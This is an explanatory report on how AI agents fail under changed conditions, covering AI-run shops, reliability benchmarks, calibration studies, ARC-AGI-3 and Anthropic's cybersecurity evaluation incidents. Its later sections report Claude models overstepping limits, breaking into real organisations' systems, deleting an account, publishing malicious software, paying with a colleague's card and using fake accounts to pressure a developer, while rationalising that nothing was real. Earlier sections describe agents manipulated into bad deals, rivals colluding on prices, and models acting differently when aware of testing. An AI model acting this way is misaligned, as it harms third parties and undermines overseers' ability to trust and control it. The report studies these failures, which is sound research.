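The agents also nearly agreed to a contract with an engineer for 400 pounds of onions in January, under which one side would pay the other the difference between the market price and $0.65 a pound. Another employee had to tell them that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. This is a weaker example, because few shopkeepers would know that law either.

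Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking the agent, so the shop probably made more bad deals than an ordinary one would. Anthropic acknowledges that these customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the later improvement. The company then let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the original and the improved set-up. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the newsroom's machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

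Anthropic was reporting on its own model and chose which incidents to describe. Because it was open about the failures, its list of errors calls for less caution than its claims of improvement.

### Separating the model from the procedures

Project Vend can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures over the same months. A clean test would run the old model with the new procedures and the new model with the old ones. Some evidence comes from the chief executive, another copy of the same model, which did not stop the generosity and partly replaced discounts with refunds. The required check helped more, but it couldn't protect the shop from a false claim about an election.

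A simulation can test different models with the same tools. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock, was simple, but the models often performed worse as a run went on. The second version covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

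Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that even the best models earn only a small fraction of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make. That figure is a calculation, not the result of a person playing the game. Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

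Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete and can email one another. In a summer 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance is not directly comparable with the $63,000, because the competing machines took customers from one another.

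Other researchers have since built simulations of supermarkets and online shops, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists several of them. But simulated customers can only do what somebody has programmed or prompted them to do, so they are unlikely to invent anything like Mihir's election.

### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to shops that serve the public. In its launch announcement, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company explained that vending machines had become too easy for the best models. Ordinary customers have less reason to try to trick the manager, so these trials avoid one weakness of Project Vend.

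The first shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, sells books, candles and gifts. Its manager, an agent named Luna, started with a budget of $100,000 and two employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna initially used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the founders helped with the lease and permits. It also reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and found an employee to come in at the last minute.

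After five months Luna had just over $60,000 left. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and the shop's use of AI had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. But the shop's losses alone are weak evidence about Luna's judgement, because a human manager might well have lost money too. Rent was $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), which comes to $37,500 over five months, nearly twice the sales.

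Luna's treatment of a late employee is more informative. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for policies. The company's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In July another employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then using a newer model, Claude Fable 5, still recorded "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

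Petersson believes a human boss would have dismissed the first employee much sooner, which is plausible, but no human manager ran the same shop for comparison. According to etailment, he also points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. This suggests that some of the leniency comes from how developers train a model to treat people, rather than from an inability to notice lateness.

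Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened the same month under an agent named Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When fresh tomatoes for the sandwiches spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones, according to Andon Labs' account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Anyone who had worked in the kitchen would have known about the stove. The tomatoes are a clearer failure of judgement, because canned tomatoes keep longer but are no use in a fresh sandwich.

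Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested Mona had no record of old orders because they had dropped out of its context window. Better record-keeping might prevent those errors, but missing records would not explain the tomatoes.

By November the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days and the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Andon Labs had switched Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the display case was empty. The agent had stopped ordering nearly all fresh food because many pastries went to waste during the summer. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps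 at room temperature, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026).

This reduced the waste, but it drove away customers. Someone who leaves without buying does not appear in the sales records, just as a missed case of sepsis produced no alert in Michigan. Rubel Ali, one of the baristas, saw office workers and families come in at lunchtime, ask for food and walk out again. The café has a telephone on the wall for complaints to Mona, but callers only heard the opening hours.

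## Controlled tests of language-model agents under changed conditions

Unlike Project Vend, a controlled test changes one thing, such as the wording of a request, and keeps everything else the same. Researchers can also repeat a task as often as they like, which is hard to do with a shop or a flooded street.

### The same request, repeated and reworded

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents running on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that call for web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in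 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Outcome consistency measures how well the five results agree. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its owner knows what to expect. A success rate of 0.8 gives 0.36, and 0.5 gives 0. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves a certain refund on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two. Its score is 0.04 whichever answer is right.

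Two agents with the same accuracy can score very differently on this measure. Suppose each succeeds 60% of the time on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 60, so it scores 1, and its owner can give the other 40 to somebody else. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its true score is 0.04, and nobody can tell which request will fail. With only five runs, the second agent's measured score would average about 0.23 by chance alone, so the test makes erratic agents look steadier than they are.

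Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the companies allow it. Tiny rounding differences in the computers' calculations can still change how a run unfolds. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be because larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes two runs more likely to differ.

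Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, with a cap at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The team made three kinds of change, one at a time:

- Tools failed at random, with a probability of 20%, for instance by returning an error.
- Data arrived in another format, with fields in a new order or dates in another style.
- A language model reworded each request in five ways without changing its meaning.

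Most models scored close to 1 on the first two. Rewording caused more trouble, and the effect varied widely between models, though the newest generally did somewhat better. An agent may cope with a broken tool but fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", which is the reverse of what most people would expect.

The good results on data formats don't extend to every change in an agent's surroundings, and Rabanser and colleagues say they tested only some of the shifts that agents meet in practice. In the refund shop, the lockers changed the meaning of "yes" without changing the data format, so an agent could score 1 on all three of these tests and still pay for empty parcels.

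Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which the team calculates as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This trend comes from two sets of tasks, each run with one choice of software around the model, and other software might give different results. Including the flawed airline tasks also made agents look less predictable, partly because a faulty answer key makes a confident correct answer look overconfident.

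### One added fact that reverses the right action

An agent should ignore a change in wording but respond to a relevant new fact, such as a product recall. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether models respond when one new fact makes the usual safe action harmful. They took 351 dilemmas from an existing safety test, each with four possible actions. Models answered each dilemma first as written, then with a short "situational update" added and the same four actions to choose from.

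In one example, a cautious agent on a file server should ordinarily wait and not interfere with users' files. In the update, a process is encrypting the server, as ransomware does. Waiting would now let it destroy more files, so the safe action is to stop the process. In another example, a robot arm is swinging towards a worker and somebody has to trigger the emergency stop.

The main measure, the brittle safety rate, covers only the dilemmas that a model got right the first time. It is the share of these in which the model kept its original answer after the update. If a model is right on 80 of 100 dilemmas and sticks to the old answer on 20 of those 80, its rate is 25%. Choi and Kwon ran the same kind of test on everyday common-sense questions, where no safety rule is involved:

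| Model | Kept the old answer: safety dilemmas | Kept the old answer: common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 19.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.8% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.9% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 11.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 35.9% | 15.5% |
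| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average | 32.4% | 15.1% |

Accuracy on the original dilemmas did not predict how the models answered after the update. In the 125 dilemmas about sharing a scarce resource, every model chose the right action more than 90% of the time before the update. Afterwards, the share of old answers they kept ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

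The models had usually registered the new fact. Choi and Kwon collected 121 written explanations of wrong answers from 11 of the models and used another language model to classify them, with spot checks by hand. Ten of the models mentioned the update in every explanation, while Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, often left it out. In about three-quarters of the explanations, the models rejected the action on principle, with phrases such as "regardless of stakes". MYCIN's rule against tetracycline was equally rigid, but these models had been given the reason for an exception.

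Like the vending agent that agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1, the models could draw the relevant distinction but didn't act on it. Training may correct this more easily than it could correct ignorance, since the models did adapt on most of the common-sense questions.

The test is also easier than real situations, because the update appears under a heading next to the question and the model doesn't have to notice the change itself. Distrusting an update is sometimes sensible, though. In some of the wrong answers, models dismissed the new fact as a likely trick, but the agent in Project Vend would have done better to be more suspicious when an employee announced the result of an imaginary vote. Human reviewers agreed that the update changed the right action in 94.3% of sampled items, but nobody gave people the whole test under the same conditions, so the results don't show how often a person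 would keep the old answer.

Choi and Kwon also tested remedies on 24 scenarios in which an agent with tools would cause a disaster by doing the usual thing. Standard safety filters, which inspect the action an agent proposes, caught none of them, presumably because an action such as waiting looks harmless by itself. A checker that also received the state of the system caught them all and raised no false alarms about correct interventions. This result is promising but preliminary, because there were few scenarios and the people who built the test chose them all.

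### Whether agents can predict their own failures

Asking for help is a useful fallback only if an agent asks at the right moments. Two studies tested whether models can do this by having them estimate their chance of success.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult repairs to real software. A second agent, running on the same model, then read each finished repair and estimated the probability that it worked.

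| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before any work began, Gemini's average prediction was 99%. Checking with another company's model would have helped little, because at that stage all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

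Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Ranking is the ability to give higher chances of success to the tasks the agent will complete than to those it will fail. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing.

An agent can be good at calibration or ranking without being good at both. Suppose it succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks. If it gives every task a 35% chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for successes and failures. If it gives each success 90% and each failure 80%, it is badly overconfident, but its owner could catch every failure by setting a threshold at 85%.

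Poor calibration is therefore the easier fault to fix. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT model's estimates using its results, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But its AUC for finished repairs was only 0.58, and rescaling can't improve that because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. Claude's AUC was 0.55 and Gemini's was 0.51. If such an agent in the refund shop sent a clerk the half of the strange requests it was least confident about, the result would be barely better than sending a random half.

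A correction that engineers work out on familiar tasks may also be wrong for unfamiliar ones, like the X-ray threshold that failed at Stanford.

More information did not help the reviewers much. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, although with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one task, an agent had to add a display setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success beforehand was 45%, with a warning that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. A reviewer who saw the finished code, which looked plausible, raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad repairs, so its ranking didn't improve. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad repairs, but the sample was too small to be sure.

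Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models were somewhat better at judging which tasks they could solve when the work was simpler. They asked models to predict, before trying, whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

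The researchers then gave each model nine job offers in a row. The model could decline an offer or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. The jobs were chosen so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect predictor would earn 50 cents per offer. The models' choices were roughly rational given their predictions, but those predictions were inaccurate. A model that expects to succeed 80% of the time, for example, expects to gain 60 cents from accepting. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their losses to decline more offers, and their profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

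On longer software repairs, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5, where estimates fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The two studies used different models and tasks, and in Kaddour's study a separate agent made the estimates. The fall in confidence is not reassuring either, because it was nearly the same size whether or not the repair was going to work.

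The Princeton results suggest that part of this is improving. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were clearly better calibrated. Ranking improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

People are overconfident as well. Barkan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which most models predicted their own scores on trivia and on guessing what drawings showed about as well as people did, or better. But that comparison covers short questions, and a programmer who has spent a day on a repair may have a much better idea of whether it works.

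When an agent can't flag its own mistakes, the person who gave it the job has to find them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out a task, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds. They showed examples to 73 experienced users, who thought the failures they considered most severe were also the hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a particular failure rated it easier to spot than those who had not. The study collected opinions about scenarios and didn't measure how many failures users actually catch. But the sepsis cases that Michigan's alarm missed fit the pattern of severe failures being hard to notice.

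### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

These tests all use familiar kinds of tasks. The best evidence that general models are becoming less brittle comes from puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the software engineer François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has published three generations of these puzzles.

The first two ARC-AGI tests showed a few pairs of coloured grids and asked for the rule that turned one into the other. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it gave up that format because it believes models had absorbed the earlier tests, by design or by accident, through training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one of the earlier tests' puzzles, a Gemini 3 model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the tests' colour code, although nobody had given the model that code.

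The new test consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys, sometimes a pointer, and no instructions, and must find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on ideas that people grasp very early, such as that objects persist and bounce off one another. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

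Scores depend on how many moves a player needs compared with the number needed by people who have never seen the game. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. The technology news site The Decoder reports that around that time, engineers wrote special software to help Claude Opus 4.6 with a game they knew. In a clear case of brittleness, the model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on one they had not prepared for.

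Six months later the picture had changed completely:

| Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | A set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ in what the surrounding software lets a model keep between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the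 score on the public games nearly tripled.

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both set-ups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard set-up treats every company's models alike and carries forward only the notes that a model selects, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard set-up at maximum effort.

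TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many news reports compare, come from different set-ups. The proper comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for models released in the same year.

The Standard set-up is the fairer way to compare models with each other, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize would presumably disagree, since it thinks a truly general system should manage under the Standard conditions.

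ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people and 135 games. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves, counting only first-time players who completed it. If the number of these players is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle move counts, according to ARC Prize's documentation.

The claim that humans can solve every game does not mean that every human can. An online commenter, momom2, objects that a game qualified if only two people in ten solved it, and that this guaranteed people a high score. The objection is sound, so the gap in March was smaller than "100% against 1%" made it look, but it also makes September's result more impressive. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96%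 of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded each game's mechanics as short rules, in a shorthand it invented during play, and used them to plan several moves ahead. In a separate trial, where it had tools for writing programs, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find a path, added rules for combat and then a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This behaviour fits the theorem that an adaptable agent must have learned a causal model.

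It also weakens the first premise of the contextual-judgement argument, because nobody had specified these mechanics and the designers had tried to prevent training on them. Astra only combined ideas it already had, such as objects, walls and movement. A defender of the premise could raise this as an objection, but the human players also had only such ideas to work with.

The scores can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier tests. This is less of a worry than it was with the grids because, under the designers' rule about distinct games, a model that had practised on other games would still have to discover the mechanics of each new one. But the practice might teach it a lot about how such games tend to work.

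### From games to real surprises

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation in the foundation's games as the same demands that real tasks make. Its report on Astra is more cautious, saying that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, nevertheless called Astra "a meaningful step change" on OpenAI's launch page, partly for its ability to handle novel environments.

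The cautious view is more accurate. Everything in an ARC-AGI-3 game is unfamiliar from the first frame, so a player has no old habit to give up. The refund agent had trouble with the lockers because nothing looked unfamiliar, and ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests that kind of situation.

Mistakes in the games also do little harm. The first level of each is deliberately easy, many games have an undo key, and players can think for as long as they want before each move. A good strategy is to try things and see what happens. A driverless car that meets a rolling roadblock can't find out what the police want this way, because it can't undo an attempt to pass the patrol car.

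In other ways the games are harder than real situations. They exclude language and culture, so a language model can use almost nothing it learned in training. Real surprises, such as the kettle recall, usually come with plenty of familiar context, so a poor score on the games would not have proved that a model was useless in a shop. For this reason, and because of the missing memory, the low March scores were weaker evidence of brittleness than they seemed.

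One argument is that reliability will improve on its own as models become more capable, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can't be overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but say this holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that agents on realistic tasks are far from it. Astra has come close to that limit on ARC-AGI-3. Rabanser and colleagues' study ended too early to show whether the same will happen on other tasks. Its newest OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and the newest model in Choi and Kwon's study was older still. A slow trend across those models is a poor basis for predicting how Astra would handle a reworded refund request, and a high score on puzzles is not much better.

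Newer models have already appeared. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of general ability. ARC-AGI-3 can do little to separate such models if they use their makers' memory features, since Astra's score left only a tenth of a point to gain, but there is still room for higher scores in the Standard set-up.

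To match what happened in the refund shop more closely, researchers could let an agent master a game and then change one rule without any visible sign. They could count how many moves the agent wastes before it stops relying on what it has learned, and have people play the same game for comparison.

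## Agents that took real computer systems for a simulation

Something close to such a hidden change of rules happened by accident in 2026, when Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into computers belonging to invented companies. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access, and several broke into the systems of real organisations. The refund agent made the same kind of mistake when it issued five hundred trial refunds through the real payment system.

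### A false statement in the instructions

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security company. In these exercises, a model must break into another machine on the network to find a piece of secret information, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the exercise machines connected to the internet without either knowing. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

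The instructions were partly true, because the exercise machines were staged. But the instructions also implied that any website a model could reach was staged. The people running the test had therefore supplied a false operating parameter.

Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Claude models already had a route to the internet, so they didn't have to break out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access, Anthropic found six that had compromised real systems, belonging to three organisations. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and compromised the same company's systems.

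BTW Media warns against turning these numbers into a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, exercise and set-up. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model came across a stranger's computer, but Anthropic's accounts don't include that number.

### How three models read the evidence

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. It then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. The model noted in its reasoning that this was a real website with real users, but it still took the company to be part of the exercise because the site had the right name and the exercise network could reach it. It downloaded data about the company's users and deleted an account.

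Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published six weeks after the first account, examines this reasoning by replaying the runs. Researchers stopped the record of a run at a chosen point, inserted a question or changed some of the evidence, and let the model continue. Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. But when researchers asked who had granted that authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always answered that it had none. It had correctly distinguished real from staged but had hardly considered whether it had permission.

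In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a booby-trapped program on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. The registry's defences against bots seemed genuine to it, and it wrote that publishing on the real registry would be "NOT okay". It then argued itself into believing that the registry was simulated. It didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the computers' date, 2026, as proof of staging.

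After that, Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence to fit its conclusion. When security companies' scanners installed the program, the model took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise. The program ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic asked the model, at many points in the record, whether its actions might affect anything real. Shortly after it settled on the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure was around 15%, and when the program went online, near action 1,400, it was almost zero.

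The third was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet, and tested whether what it had found was real. One security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a reply arrived too quickly to have come from a distant server. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet, assumed the neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

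In July Anthropic called this the behaviour it most wanted to see. It thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautioned that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. That caution was justified, because when Anthropic replayed the moment when the research model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it had a roughly even chance of stopping within 120. If the chances were not independent, it might have gone on indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is right. Mythos 5 also doesn't fit the pattern, since it was newer than Opus 4.7 but Anthropic considers its conduct the most worrying of the three.

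In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in runs that its first review had missed. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to quit eight times, but the command for quitting didn't work. It then broke into a stranger's machine, which it took for part of the exercise. Quitting was a sensible fallback, but the test set-up failed to provide it. The internal research model might also have quit if it had been given a way to. In replays where researchers let it quit without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

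### A reasonable mistake or poor judgement

In its first account, Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models and called their belief in a simulation arguably reasonable. In its September account, it retracted much of this and reported that the models had shown biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that may do harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from what they said. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

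The July reading still has some merit, because a trusted false statement can outweigh a good deal of accurate evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the instructions make a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and the model then finds five independent clues, each five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The clues shift the odds by a factor of 5⁵ = 3,125, to about 3 to 1 in favour of the real internet. But if the test's builders have copied real details so well that each clue is only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet, the model needs 73 clues to reach even odds.

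Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident by itself, and they judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but the gap between the two figures overstates how badly it reasoned during the run. The fresh copies had not seen the instructions or anything else that came before each piece, and even a perfect reasoner would judge more of the pieces real without that context. However, a perfect reasoner would not have grown more certain that it was in a simulation as evidence against this accumulated.

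Researchers replayed Mythos 5's decisions, adding stronger signs that the systems were real just before it committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, with or without the added signs. If its false belief had caused its actions, weakening the belief should have changed them, so the replays make those actions harder to excuse. The models in Choi and Kwon's test likewise mentioned the new fact but kept the old answer.

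A model could also be wrong to proceed even if it was right that it was probably in a simulation. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% when researchers asked why it was proceeding. At 5%, proceeding makes sense only if the harm to a real victim would be less than 19 times the benefit of proceeding in a simulation (0.95 ÷ 0.05). The harm of putting malicious software on strangers' computers far outweighs the benefit of finishing a test exercise, so the model should at least have stopped to check.

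Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number and for money to pay for one. Most people would surely have become suspicious at that point, though nobody tested people in the same position. People also know what year it is and can telephone the organisers, advantages that have little to do with judgement. A language model's training text stops at some date, and anything later can look invented. A person without these advantages might have misread the date too, but having to find money would still have been a strange requirement for an exercise.

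An independent investigation could help to settle this, because nearly all the evidence about the models' reasoning so far comes from Anthropic, the company that made them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and staff. No findings seem to have appeared by the end of November. Two other METR pieces on Anthropic are easily confused with this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written in August. The other, from November, is about how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed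 up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the hacking investigation.

### Why realistic tests make this harder

A test of hacking skills is useful only if it resembles a real attack, so its builders add plausible companies, websites and staff. Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore not clear evidence that a model has left the test. As tests become more realistic, a model can learn less from a target's appearance about whether it is real.

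Training may add to the problem. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and the company suspects that this biases the models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. That assumption is usually correct in training, so it works as a shortcut there. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway" (a sealed-off computing environment).

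Such excuses became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them. Anthropic has not found a single cause. It had early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly for fear that they made the model lazy, and it regrets that decision. A version of the model trained with more exercises of this kind later showed much less biased reasoning.

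It is hard to check whether newer models have improved, because the test is itself a simulation. Anthropic simulated the incidents with a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was fake. The test can't show whether they would have said the same about the real internet.

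A model's awareness that it is being tested could distort the results in either direction. According to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), Anthropic researcher Oscar O'Rahilly says that Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real. But a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. In a separate incident at the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in this case because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

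### Saying which systems are in scope

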